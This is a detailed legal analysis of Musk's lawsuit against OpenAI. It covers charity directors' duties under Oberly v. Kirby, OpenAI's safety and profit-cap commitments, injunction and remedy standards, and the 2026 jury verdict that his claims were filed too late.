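An important Delaware decision on charity directors' duties arose from a family quarrel. Fred M. Kirby set up a charitable foundation as a corporation in 1931, and his grandson Fred later ran it. In 1984 the grandson secretly made his wife and four children members, and in 1986 they voted his three siblings off the board.

The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general joined them. He also challenged a 1985 deal in which the foundation had swapped its shares in Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired, for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. Fred and his siblings, who were the foundation's four directors at the time, all held Alleghany stock themselves.

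Justice Walsh wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that the people who control such a charity owe it "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". They act beyond their legal powers (ultra vires) if they put the assets at risk or do something that is a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the goals. This is probably the best legal text for someone who wants to enforce OpenAI's mission, because the duty covers the charity's goals as well as its assets.

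But the attorney general and the siblings lost on every claim. Walsh wrote that courts cannot second-guess the wisdom of valid decisions by charity directors, just as they cannot for business directors. Fred had deceived his siblings, but the foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million under him, and nobody had proved that the charity lost money or that he profited.

The court examined the share swap more strictly because the directors had interests on both sides. They had to show that it was entirely fair to the foundation. Walsh concluded that it was, since the foundation had received the market price and done better than it would have under the available alternatives.

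The attorney general wanted the court to apply trust law, which virtually bans trustees from dealing with themselves. Walsh refused, writing that a person who sets up a charitable corporation makes a gift "outright to the corporation" and accepts the more flexible rules that come with that choice. This supports OpenAI's position that Musk's money came without conditions, though Gonzalez Rogers relied on California decisions when she let his trust claim go ahead.

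The siblings also relied on a 1966 letter from Fred's father, who left the foundation about a million Alleghany shares. In it, he said he hoped later generations of the family would take an interest in managing the foundation. Walsh called the letter a "legally insignificant expression of his hopes for the future", because neither the certificate nor the original bylaws guaranteed any Kirby a place. He would have considered it if the certificate had been ambiguous. By that reasoning, a Delaware judge might use the founders' emails to interpret the words "benefit the public", but not to add a safety rule that the founders had left out.

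Not for Private Gain used Walsh's test to oppose the December 2024 plan, arguing that taking AGI out of the nonprofit's control would itself be a palpable threat to the charitable purpose.

OpenAI answered that its mission needed capital. When it created the capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, it said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. Altman later said that OpenAI had tried to raise the money as a nonprofit and failed. In its May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI called the mission its "North Star" and said the founders had chosen a charity because they believed it was the most effective way to pursue that mission. If the charity was only a means to the mission, its directors could replace it with a better one.

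This is a good defense of what OpenAI did in 2019. The nonprofit kept control, and a board that honestly thinks it cannot pursue its purpose without investors is making the kind of decision Walsh would leave alone. The defense is weaker for the 2024 plan. Investors may have wanted the nonprofit to give up control, but the need for money does not show that the mission would be safer without that control. A judge would also defer less if the directors who approved the change stood to gain from it. OpenAI anticipated this in 2019, when it said that only directors without a financial stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

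The attorney general in the Kirby case complained that the public should not have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". Walsh replied that Delaware law gives that official the job. He added that an attorney general who does not challenge a deal in which directors have an interest effectively approves it on the public's behalf.

### Keeping assets charitable and building safely

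Two hypothetical AI laboratories both began as charities. One remains a charity, pays nobody a profit, and publishes a model that helps people make weapons. The other sells itself to investors for far less than it is worth, but tests its models thoroughly and withholds the dangerous ones. If the duty is only to keep charitable assets charitable, only the second laboratory has broken it.

Much of the argument over OpenAI has been about this narrower duty. In her March 2025 order, Gonzalez Rogers agreed that using the public's money to convert a nonprofit into a for-profit causes irreparable harm. When she had asked Musk's lawyers whether they were objecting to people taking tax deductions for gifts that then fund a business, they had said yes. Neither side had to show that the conversion would make AI more dangerous. The petition to Bonta that the San Francisco Foundation published likewise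 accused OpenAI of failing to protect charitable assets.

A judge can enforce a duty about assets without deciding how dangerous a model is. But a company may be able to satisfy that duty by paying a fair price. For example, OpenAI could buy out the nonprofit's interest, and the nonprofit could spend the money on hospitals, without anyone promising to build AGI more carefully. The California rule on using gifts for their original purpose might prevent this, but only for money OpenAI received in trust.

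Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI safety, tried to close this gap in its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024). It treated control over AGI as a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. The argument is clever because it turns the duty to protect assets into a duty to keep the power to stop a dangerous project. Dorff and Whitmer also defended the link between OpenAI and its charitable purpose in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (2025). Both had signed the open letter and Whitmer was one of Encode's lawyers, so they were not neutral observers.

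Even if a court had accepted that control was an asset, it would have protected the nonprofit's ability to put safety first without checking whether the nonprofit did so. Walsh's deference would cover most decisions about what to test and when to release. Someone has to write down a duty about safety itself, as the California Attorney General (2025) did by requiring the PBC's board to consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

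### The pledge to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project comes close to AGI first. This promise, usually called the stop-and-assist clause, concerns a race to build AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions".

The safety promise is a clause in OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles, and does not appear in the 2015 certificate of incorporation. The investor agreements gave the promise some legal force by putting the Charter's principles before profit, so an investor could not easily have sued OpenAI for keeping it.

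It is less clear who could sue OpenAI for breaking this promise. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". In law, that means an attorney general would have to act for humanity. The rival project would probably have no claim, since it gave OpenAI nothing in return for the promise. Musk would have needed to show that the promise was a term of his gifts, and none of the emails on the judge's list mentions it.

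To prove a breach, an attorney general would have to show that a rival was close to AGI and took safety seriously, and that OpenAI's directors kept competing in a way that threatened the mission. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", but Dorff and Whitmer acknowledge that experts disagree about the term's meaning. Directors who honestly thought the rival was careless would have a good defense. The attorney general would have a much stronger case if the board had admitted that the rival met both conditions and then refused to stop competing because investors would lose money.

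Encode doubted that a for-profit company with investors to satisfy could legally keep this promise. In its April 2025 letter, Not for Private Gain listed the clause's future under the December 2024 plan as "unknown", since OpenAI had not said publicly whether the PBC would honor it. When OpenAI revised the plan to leave the nonprofit in control, Not for Private Gain objected that the nonprofit's board would still lack the power to make the company put the mission first.

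### The profit caps

Altman told Congress in 2023 that "profit for investors and employees is capped by binding legal commitments". The caps were the most definite of OpenAI's promises, because a contract set a number that a court can compare with a payment.

OpenAI owed its promise to cap investors' returns mainly to its own nonprofit, which OpenAI said in 2019 would own any returns above the caps. Paying an investor more than the contract allowed would clearly have breached it. The public had only an indirect interest, through the charity.

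But the nonprofit could agree to give up the caps, and the October 2025 restructuring removed them. If everyone whose consent the contracts required had agreed, removing the caps did not breach the contracts. The legal question would then be whether the nonprofit's directors got enough in return, which involves Walsh's duty to protect the charity's assets.

Whether the nonprofit would receive more under the caps or as a stockholder depends on how much money OpenAI eventually pays out. If the total cap is $250 billion and the foundation's stake is 26 percent, the two arrangements break even at a payout of about $338 billion, ignoring later share issues and the rising ceiling on Microsoft's returns. At a payout of $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $750 billion under the caps but would receive only $260 billion as a stockholder. At $300 billion, it would have received $50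 billion under the caps and would receive $78 billion as a stockholder.

In 2019 OpenAI said that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and employees. If that forecast was right, the nonprofit gave up most of what it could have received. A director could reply that the forecast was a hope, and that stock is worth something even if OpenAI never reaches the caps on investor and employee returns.

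The profit caps could promote safety only through investors' incentives, and they did not require OpenAI to test anything. Investors who had reached their cap would have gained nothing more from a risky release, but until then they had the same reasons to hurry as investors in any other company.

### The power to cancel equity

In an October 2022 text message, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". This would have been a highly unusual power, because it would have let the board wipe out the ownership stakes of investors and employees. OpenAI published the message two years later, and Encode quoted it.

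Altman did not name the clause that gave the board the power to abolish owners' stakes. A board cannot normally do this just by announcing it, so the power would have to come from agreements the owners had accepted. Under the milder terms described in the notice at the front of the Aestas agreement, the company could put all its cash into research and might never make a profit, but its investors would keep their stakes.

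Even if the board had the power Altman described, it had not promised anyone to use it. The directors' only obligation would have been to use their powers loyally for the charity. An attorney general might have a case if the directors saw a serious danger and refused to act because they wanted to protect their own shares. If they had considered cancelling the equity and decided that a delay would be enough, a court would almost certainly have let that decision stand.

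A lawsuit would be much more likely if the board did use the power. Investors who had lost billions of dollars would argue that the cancellation was not "needed for safety", and a judge would have to decide how dangerous the system was to settle a dispute about money. The board would also have wiped out its employees' stakes when it most needed those employees to make the system safe.

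## What a court can order, before and after trial

A plaintiff who has standing and alleges breach of a legal duty must still ask for something a judge has the power to order. Musk first asked the court to stop OpenAI from changing its structure while the case went on. Later, but still before trial, he asked for final orders that would take back money, remove OpenAI's leaders, undo the restructuring, and permanently hold the company to its founding commitments.

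### The test for a preliminary injunction

A judge rules on a preliminary injunction before hearing the evidence at trial, so the standard is high. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court required a plaintiff to show four things:

1. He is likely to win the case.
2. He is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later judgment could not put right.
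3. The balance of equities favors him. The judge compares what an injunction would cost one side with what going without it would cost the other.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

The Ninth Circuit also uses a "sliding scale", which lets a strong showing on one factor make up for a weaker showing on another. Under *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), a plaintiff who has not shown that he will probably win can still get an injunction if he raises "serious questions going to the merits" and the balance of hardships tips sharply in his favor. He must also show that irreparable harm is likely and that the order would be in the public interest.

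Musk, xAI and Zilis asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California for four orders, three of which had little to do with OpenAI's mission. In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to issue one about OpenAI's alleged instruction to investors not to fund its rivals, because the plaintiffs relied mostly on newspaper articles. She refused another about two people with Microsoft ties on OpenAI's board because both had left before the plaintiffs sued, and a third about self-dealing for lack of standing. The fourth request, from Musk, was to stop any step towards turning OpenAI, Inc. into a for-profit.

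### Why the injunction failed

Based on the founders' emails, Gonzalez Rogers considered it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, so Musk had not shown that he was likely to win. She wrote that the other three factors depended on the same question. Assuming there was a trust, she found that all three favored Musk.

On the public interest, she looked at the charitable purposes in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and agreed that the public would benefit from stopping a transfer that put those purposes at risk. On the balance of equities, she noted that Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She did not think it unfair to make them keep OpenAI's corporate form for a while, provided the case moved quickly.

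The irreparable harm the judge accepted was to the public, whose taxes had subsidized donations to OpenAI through deductions. Musk's lawyers had at first described the harm as a competitive advantage, because OpenAI had raised tax-subsidized money to develop technology and then moved it into for-profit companies. A month before her order, the judge had called it a "stretch" to say that Musk would suffer irreparable harm (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025, *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn't stopped*). She added in a footnote to the order that Musk's own bid for OpenAI's assets undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

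Gonzalez Rogers set out the sliding scale but never explained how it applied to Musk's trust claim. He probably lost because three of the factors favored him only if the trust existed. If it did not, an injunction would have let a donor with no claim on OpenAI's assets hold up its plans. Had those factors favored him either way, he might have qualified under the scale, since the fourth was a toss-up, which seems enough to count as a serious question.

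This reasoning did not depend on whether AI is dangerous. Encode had argued in its proposed brief that the public interest included safety, but the judge relied on the certificate, which does not mention safety. A plaintiff who based a claim of harm on the dangers of AI would have trouble meeting the *Winter* test, which requires harm to be likely. Many warnings about AGI concern a catastrophe that may be improbable but would be enormous. The plaintiff would also have to show that the change in corporate structure would cause the harm, and that the harm would occur before the trial ended.

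The injunction would have kept the nonprofit in control and the profit caps in place until trial, but OpenAI could still have trained and released any model. OpenAI told the court that the order would "debilitate" its business. If that was true, a shortage of money might have slowed its work, but it would not have given OpenAI any particular reason to test its models more carefully. Its competitors would have continued their work as before.

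### The offer of an early trial

Gonzalez Rogers offered Musk a trial in the autumn of 2025 on the conversion claim, and possibly on the related contract claims, if the parties put everything else on hold. She did not expect the full case to be ready until 2027 or 2028. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quoted Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, as saying they intended to accept.

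An early trial can largely serve the purpose of an injunction if it finishes before the disputed deal closes, but this one came too late. In April 2025 the judge set the trial for the following spring, as Reuters reported in *Musk and OpenAI jury trial to begin in spring next year* (2025). OpenAI disclosed the revised restructuring in September and completed it on 28 October, six months before the jury heard any evidence.

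Musk did not ask the judge to block the revised deal. OpenAI (2026) later used this against him, pointing out that his 2024 motion had relied on the lack of approval from the two attorneys general, who had since allowed the deal. A second motion would have been harder to win, both for that reason and because the nonprofit was now keeping control. Still, September 2025 was his last chance to ask the court to preserve the old structure, because after October he would have to ask it to undo the new one.

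### Where the billions came from

On 16 January 2026 Musk told the court what he wanted if he won. He claimed disgorgement from OpenAI and Microsoft, in amounts calculated by C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist who was his expert witness. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits, gave the ranges:

| Defendant | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $65.50 billion | $109.43 billion |
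| Microsoft | $13.30 billion | $25.06 billion |
| Total | $78.80 billion | $134.49 billion |

Many news reports took their $134 billion figure from the high total. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) traced that figure to the same notice and expert.

For OpenAI's share, Wazzan started with the current value of the for-profit business and multiplied it by the nonprofit's stake. He then multiplied the result by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk, which he put at 50 to 75 percent. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers listed his four grounds for that percentage:

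- Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before he left in 2018
- the stake Musk would have had in a for-profit that the founders sketched out in 2017
- Musk's stake in xAI
- help he gave OpenAI other than money

OpenAI objected that this was not an accepted method. Local News Matters reported that at a hearing in March, the judge pressed Musk's lawyers on Wazzan's qualifications and seemed satisfied when she heard that he had also funded startups. She allowed his evidence, explaining that she had to decide whether the method was reliable enough to hear, not whether she agreed with it. She decided to wait until after trial to rule on an objection that he had counted some of the money twice.

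The calculation treats Musk much like an early investor. A donor to a charity gets no shares, so neither Musk's stake in xAI nor the stake he might have held in a for-profit OpenAI is a good measure of what he lost when the charity changed.

The larger figures are harder to trace. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026), an NPR report, said OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to give up as much as $150 billion, and Goldman used the same number. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) gave $180 billion and credited CNBC. Neither report named a filing or an expert report as the source. Wazzan's method gives a higher figure as OpenAI's valuation rises, which might explain the difference. Still, $134 billion is the safer figure to quote.

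### Who would have received the money

In January Musk wanted the money for himself. OpenAI's share, up to $109 billion, would have come from the nonprofit, the charity his suit was meant to protect. Nine months earlier, California's deputy attorney general had refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf, citing the fact that he appeared to want to use the charity's assets himself.

On 7 April, less than three weeks before trial, Musk gave up any award to himself and asked for the gains to go to the OpenAI charity (Musk, 2026, *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*). The amended notice contained no dollar amounts, so it cannot be the source of the $150 billion or $180 billion figures.

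The change also made most of Wazzan's calculation useless. According to OpenAI, he had testified that all the gains he calculated for OpenAI belonged to the nonprofit, and a court cannot help the nonprofit by ordering it to pay itself. The only gains he calculated that another defendant could still pay to the nonprofit were Microsoft's, at $13 billion to $25 billion. Altman and Brockman might owe something too, but OpenAI noted that Wazzan had not calculated either man's gains.

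OpenAI called the new notice an ambush. It also argued that Musk was now bringing claims on the charity's behalf, which the judge had already held he had no standing to do. If OpenAI was right, a donor could sue for breach of a charitable trust but could not ask the court to return the trust's property. That would be a strange result, since section 5142 lets a person with standing "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for or to otherwise remedy" a breach.

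Gonzalez Rogers let the trial go ahead, but she had "significant reservations" about Musk's promise not to benefit. She ordered him to file a sworn waiver covering himself, xAI and any fund he controls, according to MLex's *Musk ordered by US judge to file pledge* (2026).

A richer nonprofit could pay for more safety research but would not have to. Musk also asked for disgorgement, which would make Altman and Brockman give up any equity and other personal gains they had made from the business. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he received no stake in the October 2025 restructuring, so an order to hand over shares would mainly have affected Brockman. It might have helped safety a little, because Brockman would have had less to gain from an early release. But other executives, employees and investors would have kept their shares and still wanted OpenAI to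 grow. Disgorgement might have more influence on the founders of the next laboratory that starts as a charity, who would know that a court could take whatever they made from converting it.

### Why the jury had no say in remedies

In federal court, parties generally have a right to a jury when they claim damages, but judges decide equitable remedies such as injunctions. Musk argued in the spring that his disgorgement claim counted as damages. The judge disagreed and treated the $134 billion claim as equitable. According to Daily Journal's *Musk can't seek punitive damages in OpenAI fraud case, judge rules* (2026), she therefore also ruled out punitive damages, which are extra money awarded as punishment.

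The judge first planned a single trial (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 1*, 2026). She changed her mind after Musk's April notice added requests to remove OpenAI's leaders and reverse its restructuring. On 16 April the parties accepted her proposal to hear remedies separately from liability, with an advisory jury for the liability phase (Berg, *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*, 2026). Jurors can decide whether somebody broke a promise, but they are poorly placed to write detailed orders about how a company should be owned and run.

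The jury began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May, and the judge started hearing arguments on remedies in its absence. At 10:23 she learned that the jury had reached a verdict. Its finding that Musk had sued too late ended the hearing before she ruled on any remedy. *'Constantly Shifting': Judge Rips Musk, OpenAI As Trial Nears* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a month earlier she had doubted whether she had authority to grant what he wanted. The dismissal left that question open.

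### Removing Altman and Brockman

Musk wanted Altman removed from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman removed from their jobs at the company. OpenAI replied that section 5223 of California's Corporations Code lets only a director, a minimum number of members, or the attorney general ask a court to remove a director, and Musk was none of these. He cited two cases in which charity directors were removed, but California's attorney general had brought both.

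OpenAI probably had the better argument about Altman's seat on the nonprofit's board. Musk relied on the broad wording of section 5142, and a judge would hesitate to let donors use it to do what a more specific section reserves for others.

The effect of a removal on safety would depend on the replacements, and the remaining directors would probably look for a chief executive with similar plans. If a court removed someone for enriching himself, his successor could release models just as quickly. A court order would at least be harder to reverse than the OpenAI board's decision to fire Altman in November 2023, since he was back within days.

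### Undoing a completed restructuring

Musk called reversing the restructuring his most fundamental request. He cited three cases to show that courts can break up companies after a deal has closed. In one, *Steves & Sons v. JELD-WEN* (2021), a federal appeals court upheld an order to unwind a merger in a private lawsuit filed four years after the deal closed.

All three were competition cases about mergers. A judge can often unwind a merger by ordering the buyer to sell the business it bought. OpenAI's change is harder to reverse because it altered what investors owned. A judge would have to turn ordinary stock back into capped interests, but anyone who bought stock after October 2025 never held a capped interest.

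OpenAI argued that many people had arranged their affairs around the new structure. This is a serious objection, since most of them had done nothing wrong. It is weaker for those who took part in the restructuring, because Musk's lawsuit was well known and already had a trial date. But Musk let the deal close without objecting in court, then waited more than five months to ask for its reversal. His lawyers also told the judge in March that they would not discuss the restructuring in much detail at trial.

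The attorneys general's decisions would not have settled the matter. California's agreement with OpenAI says it has "no impact on any other case", and Gonzalez Rogers kept the details of both reviews from the jury. She could still have considered them when deciding whether a reversal was fair.

A corporate restructuring becomes harder to undo as more people buy shares in the company. SiliconANGLE wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI was reportedly hoping to sell shares to the public by the end of the year. A judge who found a breach after such a sale might prefer to leave existing shares in place and compensate the nonprofit in another way, such as by giving it a larger stake or more independent directors.

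It is also unclear which earlier structure OpenAI would go back to. Reversing only the 2025 deal would bring back the capped-profit structure, which Musk also objected to. Musk's expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, testified that his concern was with "earlier" restructurings. To restore the charity of 2015, a judge would have to move OpenAI's staff and technology back into the nonprofit, which would then need to pay for its computing without investors. Many employees might leave for competitors, including Musk's.

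The safety benefit of going back to capped profits is doubtful. That structure did not prevent fast commercial growth, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT and took most of Microsoft's money under it. A reversal could also remove a safeguard. Under the agreement that let the restructuring proceed, the PBC's board must consider only the mission on safety and security questions, and that duty might lapse without the PBC.

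### Supervising safety by court order

The request most closely related to safety was for a permanent injunction requiring the nonprofit and the company to honor commitments to "safety-first AI development", open research and the broad benefit of humanity. The court would have kept authority over any future product release, fundraising or corporate deal that touched on these commitments. If OpenAI disobeyed, the judge could have held it in contempt and fined it.

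OpenAI called this "not remotely administrable" and said the judge would have to police business decisions indefinitely and would displace the attorneys general, who already supervise the nonprofit. OpenAI had an obvious interest in avoiding supervision, but the practical problem is real. Federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what a party must do or not do, so that people know when they are breaking it. The phrase "safety-first" does not specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release.

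The commitments could also conflict. Publishing a powerful model would honor the promise of open research, but people might misuse the model. If OpenAI kept it private to prevent misuse, the judge would have to decide whether the danger was great enough to justify breaking that promise.

Musk would have had unusual power under such an order. When a defendant disobeys an injunction, the plaintiff who won it is normally the one who goes back to court. Musk, who owns xAI, could have challenged each new OpenAI product as a breach, and even a weak challenge might have delayed a release.

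A judge could make supervision easier by appointing an independent monitor. Musk's notice mentioned one who oversaw the J. Paul Getty Trust, a large arts charity, after financial misconduct by its head. A monitor for OpenAI would need to understand AI as well as accounts. The order could then cover things that are fairly easy to check, such as whether the board received the test results before a release and whether directors with a financial interest stayed out of the vote.

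This kind of order could improve safety by making it harder for managers to skip a review or hide a bad result from the board. Directors could still read the results and release the model. Unless Musk's gifts had created a duty about safety, a judge would have had little basis for ordering even a safety review.

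## Time limits and the 2026 verdict

Musk lost his chance at any of these orders because he sued too late. A limitation period is the time within which a plaintiff must file a claim. Legislatures set these periods because witnesses forget and documents disappear, and because investors and employees should eventually be able to rely on a company's arrangements.

The start of the limitations period is easy to identify when a wrong happens on a single day, but OpenAI changed its structure in stages over several years. The two sides disagreed about which stage should have prompted Musk to sue.

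### When a claim arises

In the January 2026 ruling that FindLaw published, Gonzalez Rogers set out California's rules on time limits. A claim normally arises once the last thing the plaintiff must prove has happened. Under the discovery rule, if the plaintiff had no way of knowing about the wrong, the period starts later, when he discovers the claim or has reason to discover it. The period can start before he has proof, because he has to start asking questions once he knows enough to make a reasonable person suspicious.

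She drew on *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions*, a 2013 California Supreme Court decision. A customer who leased copiers said that Canon kept charging him for test copies its technicians had made. The court held that each wrongful charge started its own limitation period, a rule called continuous accrual, so he could sue over the recent charges even if he was too late for the older ones. Courts sometimes go further and treat a series of small wrongs as one wrong that ends with the last of them, but the court refused to do that for the copier charges.

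OpenAI's history is harder to classify than a series of monthly bills because each deal was different and built on the one before. If every deal with Microsoft was a separate breach, Musk had until January 2026 to sue over the January 2023 investment, even if he was too late to sue over the others. If the breach was creating the for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and he knew about it then, the three-year limit ended in March 2022.

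The jurors seem to have received an all-or-nothing version of the rule. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026), a claim was late if Musk knew, or should have known, at any time before the cutoff that he could bring it. Under this rule, the 2023 investment did not start a new period and could only help Musk argue that no earlier event had given him a claim he could recognize.

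### The three cutoff dates

The cutoff date for a claim is the day Musk filed it minus the limitations period. The periods below come from the jury instructions, as reported by Piedmont Exedra.

| Claim | Filed | Period | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust (Altman, Brockman, OpenAI) | 5 August 2024 | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment (Altman, Brockman, OpenAI) | 5 August 2024 | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
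| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | 14 November 2024 | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) also gives the August 2021 date in its summary of the verdict form. Piedmont Exedra gives Microsoft's cutoff as November 2022 in one passage, but that must be an error, because three years before November 2024 is November 2021.

Microsoft's date is different because Musk added the company to the case later. The gap probably didn't matter, since none of the disputed events took place between August and November 2021.

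The period for unjust enrichment was shorter because Musk's lawyers told the judge that this claim rested on quasi-contract, in which a court treats people as if they had made a contract so that one of them cannot keep an unfair gain. He would have had three years if they had chosen to base the claim on fraud.

### The competing timelines

OpenAI argued that Musk had known enough years before any of these dates. It relied mainly on these events:

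- **2017:** Musk began to suspect that he "was being swindled", as he later testified, and stopped his quarterly gifts of $5 million.
- **August 2018:** Altman sent him a term sheet for the for-profit subsidiary. Musk did not reply.
- **March 2019:** Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement. Musk did not reply to that either, but once the news was out he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit.
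- **July 2019:** Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment.
- **September 2020:** After reports that Microsoft had an exclusive license to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He made his last payment to OpenAI the same month.

Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, repeatedly cited the September 2020 post at trial. Musk had named Microsoft in the post, which he wrote 14 months before Microsoft's cutoff.

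Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had kept the important parts from him. When Altman told Musk about the subsidiary in 2019, Altman wrote that investors "should never expect a profit". Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the profit cap was or that the nonprofit had moved nearly all its intellectual property into the subsidiary.

*How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026) collects some of Musk's trial testimony from courtroom reporting and includes arguments for both sides drafted with AI. Musk testified that a company with capped profits "hasn't violated the nonprofit's goal". He also said that Altman had texted him after the September 2020 post to reassure him that OpenAI was keeping to its nonprofit mission.

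By Musk's account, the turning point was Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which his lawyer Steven Molo called a "horse of a different color". Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) dated Musk's discovery to late 2022, while the January ruling dated it to 2023. Either date would have put all three claims within the time limits.

Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported Musk's argument that Microsoft's 2023 investment had removed the profit caps. That investment still had a cap, but the cap rose each year and would have reached about $370 billion after ten increases, so it would have restrained Microsoft less and less. OpenAI did not abolish the caps until more than a year after Musk sued.

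Each side had to make an awkward argument. OpenAI and Microsoft said that they had done nothing wrong and that, if they had, Musk should have noticed by 2021. Defendants may argue in the alternative like this, though it can sound odd to a jury. Musk had to say that the 2019 structure was acceptable, even though one of his main complaints was that OpenAI had moved its staff and technology out of the charity that year.

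OpenAI had the stronger argument here, particularly on open source. Musk claimed he gave money on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. In September 2020 he wrote that the GPT-3 license "does seem like the opposite of open", so it is hard to believe he first learned in 2023 that OpenAI was keeping its technology closed.

The nonprofit term is a closer question. In 2020 a charity still controlled the business and investors' returns were capped, so a donor could reasonably have thought the arrangement was charitable. But Musk believed Microsoft had captured the charity, and he was well placed to find out more. He had co-chaired the board, and Zilis, who worked for him, was a director for part of this period. If he had asked a few questions about the cap and the transfer of technology, he might have learned most of what he later put in his complaint.

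### Why the judge left the dates to a jury

Before trial, OpenAI twice asked the judge to throw out the case as filed too late, first in a motion to dismiss and then in a motion for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial). On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. Musk had alleged that he learned of the breach within the limitations period, so his claims survived that motion.

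On summary judgment, a judge must read the evidence in the light most favorable to the side opposing the motion, and can end the case only if no reasonable jury could find for that side. Quoting a Ninth Circuit decision, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that a party seeking summary judgment on when someone had notice of a fraud faces an "extremely difficult burden". Musk's suspicions in 2017 did not prove that he knew OpenAI was deceiving him, because Altman and Brockman had reassured him afterwards and he had kept paying the rent. She concluded that two accounts of when he should have known were plausible, and left the jury to choose between them.

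In that ruling, she discussed time limits for the fraud and unjust enrichment claims. OpenAI challenged the charitable trust claim on other grounds, namely Musk's standing and the lack of a specific purpose for his gifts. Fortune (2026) reported that the fraud claims were no longer in the case when the trial began.

At the January hearing, the judge indicated that she would probably have a jury first decide when the alleged fraud took place, and go on to the rest only if Musk had sued in time, according to The Republic (2026). Instead, the jury heard all the liability evidence together and then answered the timing questions first. A separate trial on timing might have saved most of the three weeks, but it would have been hard to keep short because jurors could not decide when Musk should have noticed a broken promise without hearing what Altman and Brockman had promised and done.

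### What the jury decided

The nine jurors reached a unanimous verdict on 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours. Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, described the completed form. The jurors answered yes to Question 1, whether Musk had brought the trust claim too late, and yes to Question 3, which asked the same about unjust enrichment. Following the instructions on the form, they skipped everything else. They therefore gave no answer on whether:

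- Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust
- Altman, Brockman or OpenAI had broken its terms or enriched themselves unfairly
- Microsoft had knowingly helped
- laches applied, a defense based on unreasonable delay that harms the defendant
- Musk had "unclean hands", meaning misconduct of his own connected with the dispute, such as his alleged attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business

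Some reports overstated the jury's findings. Daily Journal wrote that Microsoft had also won on the limitation period, but the jurors never reached the questions about Microsoft. The judge dismissed the claim against Microsoft along with the others, and nobody ruled on the November 2021 cutoff. FindLaw wrote that the jury had concluded Musk knew of the change before 2021. The relevant date was August 2021, and the jurors may have concluded only that he should have known before then. They did not name the event that should have alerted him.

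The lawyers disagreed about how much the verdict meant. Molo called the defense "technical". William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, told reporters, "It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one", and said the jury had found that Musk held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Savitt was right that the jurors had to weigh years of evidence about what Musk knew, but they answered no question about his motives. They could also find his claims late without believing the claims had merit. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes such a verdict as "a statement about timing, not purpose".

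Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding, saying "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict" and that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Because a judge weighs the evidence herself after a trial with an advisory jury, she was free to be much less generous to Musk than she had been in January. She issued her written order on 20 May, Mondaq reported.

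The verdict doesn't bind donors who took no part in the case. A donor who could show that he first learned of the problem from Musk's original lawsuit, in February 2024, might have until February 2027 to sue for breach of trust, but he would have to explain why he missed OpenAI's announcement in 2019.

### The appeal

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and accused the judge of using the jury "as a fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) says only that he would appeal, though its headline suggests he already had.

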